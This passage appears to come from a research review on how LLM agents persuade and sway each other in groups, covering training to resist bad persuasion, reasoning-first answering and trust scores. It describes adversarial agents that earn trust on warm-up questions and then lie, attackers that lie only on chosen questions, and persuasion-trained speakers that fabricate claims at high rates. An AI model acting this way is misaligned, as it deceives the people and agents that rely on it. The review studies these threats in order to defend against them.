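The same researchers paired the 70B model with the untrained 8B model. Alone, the large model answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly and the small one 62%. After discussion, the pair's average accuracy was about 75% if the small model spoke first but only 69% if the large one did. Both models had already answered alone, so the one that spoke first was also the first to read the other's answer and have a chance to switch to it. When the large model spoke first, it often adopted the small model's mistakes.

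When the large model had balanced training, the pair scored 75% and 73% in the two orders. When it had resist-only training, the pair scored about 52%, worse than the small model alone. The best pairs were only about two points more accurate than the large model alone, so the main benefit was to raise the small model to the large model's level.

On questions that required several steps of common-sense reasoning, pairs with the balanced model scored about 78% in both orders, roughly four points above the large model alone. The researchers did not test how much either model would have gained by reconsidering without a partner. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, that kind of reconsidering accounted for the whole gain in the vote.

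### Holistic DPO

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) extended balanced training to multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. They spent three turns trying to persuade a model of a wrong answer if its first answer was right, or of the right answer if its first answer was wrong. Their training method, Holistic DPO, combines examples of resisting and accepting persuasion with examples that train the model to answer correctly before any persuasion.

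In the best-known result, Holistic DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B under misleading persuasion from 4.21% to 76.54% on safety questions, but only from 1.25% to 9.93% on knowledge questions. These figures include questions the model got wrong before any persuasion, so they partly reflect its initial accuracy, which training raised from 72% to 89% on safety questions. The next table removes this effect by showing the share of initial answers the model changed.

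| Method | Safety: right answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 81% | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| Resist-only | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Holistic DPO | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

Holistic DPO made the model highly selective on safety, with a 56-point difference between corrections and mistakes, but the difference on knowledge was only 16 points. One likely reason is that safe answers share features a model can learn to recognise, while questions about law or engineering require knowledge that training on conversations does not supply. The model answered only 38% of the knowledge questions correctly before persuasion, so it often had no sound basis for choosing.

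The test questions came from the same two collections as the training questions, and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the arguments for both. Part of the success on safety could therefore come from learning to spot how GPT-4o mini writes when it defends a false answer. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained a model newer than Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

### Do reasons help agents choose?

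In two experiments, adding reasons to a message increased beneficial and harmful persuasion about equally. If agents weigh the reasons they hear, beneficial persuasion should increase more. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents only their peers' answers. After adjusting for how many peers had agreed with each agent, 33% of wrong agents with at least one right peer adopted a right answer, and 24% of right agents adopted a wrong one. Adding the peers' reasoning raised these shares to 40% and 32%, so selectivity, the difference between them, stayed at about eight points.

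Tan and colleagues compared the effect of arguing for an answer with that of merely repeating it. Repetition led GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to correct 78% of their wrong answers and abandon 32% of their right ones. Arguments that cited evidence raised these figures to 86% and 41%. The seven smaller models were swayed slightly less by such arguments than by repetition. These arguments were a hard test because one model had written persuasive arguments for both true and false answers.

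Agents may also respond to features that only look like good reasoning. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that write out their thinking before they answer. These models argued for wrong answers to questions that the listener had first answered correctly. In one comparison, the arguments succeeded 46% of the time without the persuader's thinking attached and 66% with it. But meaningless padding of the same length raised success to 62%, so most of the effect came from length. Content still mattered, since attaching another model's mismatched thinking reduced success to 32%.

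An agent's own explanation may not show why it changed its mind either. Batra and colleagues made agents choose an answer before they wrote their reasons. Among Qwen3.5 9B agents that changed their answers during debate, this early choice matched the new answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% for agents that reconsidered alone. The peers' messages had often changed the agent's answer before it wrote any reasoning.

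Debates with a judge have produced more encouraging results. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) cites work by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, especially debaters optimised to be persuasive. Those judges heard a case for each side, whereas an agent in a group may hear only the majority's case.

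Speakers can adapt to their listeners too, and making listeners harder to persuade can teach speakers to lie more. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes speakers trained with a reward for how far they moved a listener's belief, regardless of method. After 100 training steps, they used false information 73% of the time with a neutral listener and nearly 100% of the time with a stubborn one. On one set of test cases, the number of claims they fabricated for a stubborn listener rose from about one per conversation to more than six.

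### When thinking first helps

Models that think before answering are harder to mislead. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, turning on a listener's thinking mode reduced successful persuasion by 8% on average, and by 30% when the persuader shared its own thinking. Asking ordinary models to think step by step helped slightly. But on the questions with known answers, every listener started with the correct answer, so the results do not show whether thinking makes agents more selective or only more stubborn.

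Resisting persuasion and persuading others are also separate abilities. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o resisted misinformation far better. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was good at both. Among the models Laustsen and colleagues tested, only gpt-oss-20b was good at both. A model that is persuasive and hard to persuade would gain influence in a mixed group whether or not it was right.

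Hussain and Nielbo measured how readily peers could persuade 23 open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, toward right and wrong answers. Each model answered alone and then was shown several peers unanimously giving a different answer, which was wrong if the model had been right and right if it had been wrong. They also tested six instructions meant to help models resist wrong peers. The table shows, in percentage points, the effects of four of them on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions.

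| Instruction | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Decide on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Consider a dissenter who gives another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Reason step by step, all subjects | +2.6 | +2.2 |
| Reason step by step, subjects with answers that can be worked out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason step by step, subjects that rely on recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

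Every instruction that asked for an immediate answer made models keep more right answers but accept fewer corrections. This includes the instruction to decide on the merits, which the researchers had written to avoid that trade-off. Without further evidence, a model can only lean more towards its own answer or more towards its peers'. Reasoning gives it an independent check, and in subjects such as mathematics and physics, reasoning helped models both keep more right answers and accept more corrections.

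The gain disappeared on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, presumably because the models could rarely finish a correct derivation. They answered only 37% of the questions correctly. Reasoning should help current frontier models on harder questions, since they can solve many more of them, but the experiment did not include those models. Qu and colleagues found a weaker effect in small models, where step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful changes only when all the peers were wrong.

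The improvement in both measures does not prove that reasoning makes agents better at judging what their peers say. The models had first answered without reasoning, and no condition let them reason without hearing from peers. Some of the extra corrections may therefore be answers the models would have worked out alone. Either way, developers would do well to have agents derive their own answers before reading anyone else's. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a source or running a calculation would help even more, though they have not tested this.

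### Trust scores

Agents that cannot judge an argument may still be able to judge its source. Abedini and colleagues gave each agent a trust score based on questions whose answers the system's owner knew. The score depended on the agent's first answer, before it had read any others. The owner attached the score to the agent's messages and told the agents reading them to add up the scores behind each option instead of counting its supporters. Agents could not change their own scores.

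The researchers compared three ways of scoring the agents. Under fixed scores, each agent's score was the square of its accuracy on ten warm-up questions, so an agent that was right 80% of the time scored 0.64. Under updated scores, every agent began at 0.5, and the owner adjusted the scores after a random 20% of the real questions. The combined version started from the warm-up scores and updated them in the same way.

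The table shows attack success, averaged over the same three attacker positions as before (hub, leaf and fully connected). In the last two rows, the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly to earn trust, then began to lie.

| Attacker and scores | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies, no scores | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
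| Always lies, updated scores | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always lies, fixed scores | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Earns trust first, fixed scores | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Earns trust first, combined scores | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked very well against an attacker that lied from the start, but they made models much more vulnerable to one that earned trust before lying. In that case, average attack success across the five models rose from 22% without scores to 73% with fixed scores. Continuing to update the scores was the best defence, but it only brought the average back to 22%. Compared with having no scores, updating helped Ministral and Qwen but left the other three models more vulnerable.

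The agents seem to have made matters worse by the way they used the scores. In a fully connected group of six, four honest peers with scores of 0.64 each have a combined score of 2.56, against 1 for a fully trusted attacker. Yet the attack on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 95% of the time on average over the three positions, and so at least 85% of the time in each. Unless the honest agents had done very badly in the warm-up, they must often have followed the most trusted speaker instead of adding up the scores. A program that added up the scores for them would avoid this mistake.

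### When past accuracy misleads

Trust scores require questions with known answers, and a short test gives only a rough estimate. On a ten-question test, an agent that is right 60% of the time will outscore one that is right 80% of the time about one time in ten. A longer test is more accurate, but many of the problems people most want agents to discuss, such as forecasts or open research questions, don't have known answers yet.

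Language models can extract some of this information themselves. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models read a record of earlier interactions and had to identify the most reliable of four peers. On hard science questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more than 85% of the time. Two small Qwen3 models succeeded 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

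Even an accurate record may not apply to the next question, because an agent that is good at arithmetic may be poor at medicine. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) therefore studies reputations that depend on the skill a task requires. Scoring each skill separately takes more data, since ten questions spread evenly over five skills leave only two for each. A developer can make up for the missing data by pulling each score towards the agent's overall record, but an attacker could then earn trust on one skill and exploit it on another.

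An attacker can also answer 95% of questions correctly and lie only about the few it cares about. Under the squared rule, it scores 0.90, while an honest agent that is right 80% of the time scores 0.64. Random checks do not solve this, because the attacker is more accurate on most questions.

If nobody knows the answers, agents could rate one another instead, but many such systems can be exploited. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* cites a 2005 proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that in a broad class of them, including those that resemble PageRank, an attacker can gain by creating false identities that vouch for one another. Letting agents rate themselves is no better. In another study the paper cites, assigning tasks according to the quality agents claimed for themselves worked worse than assigning them at random.
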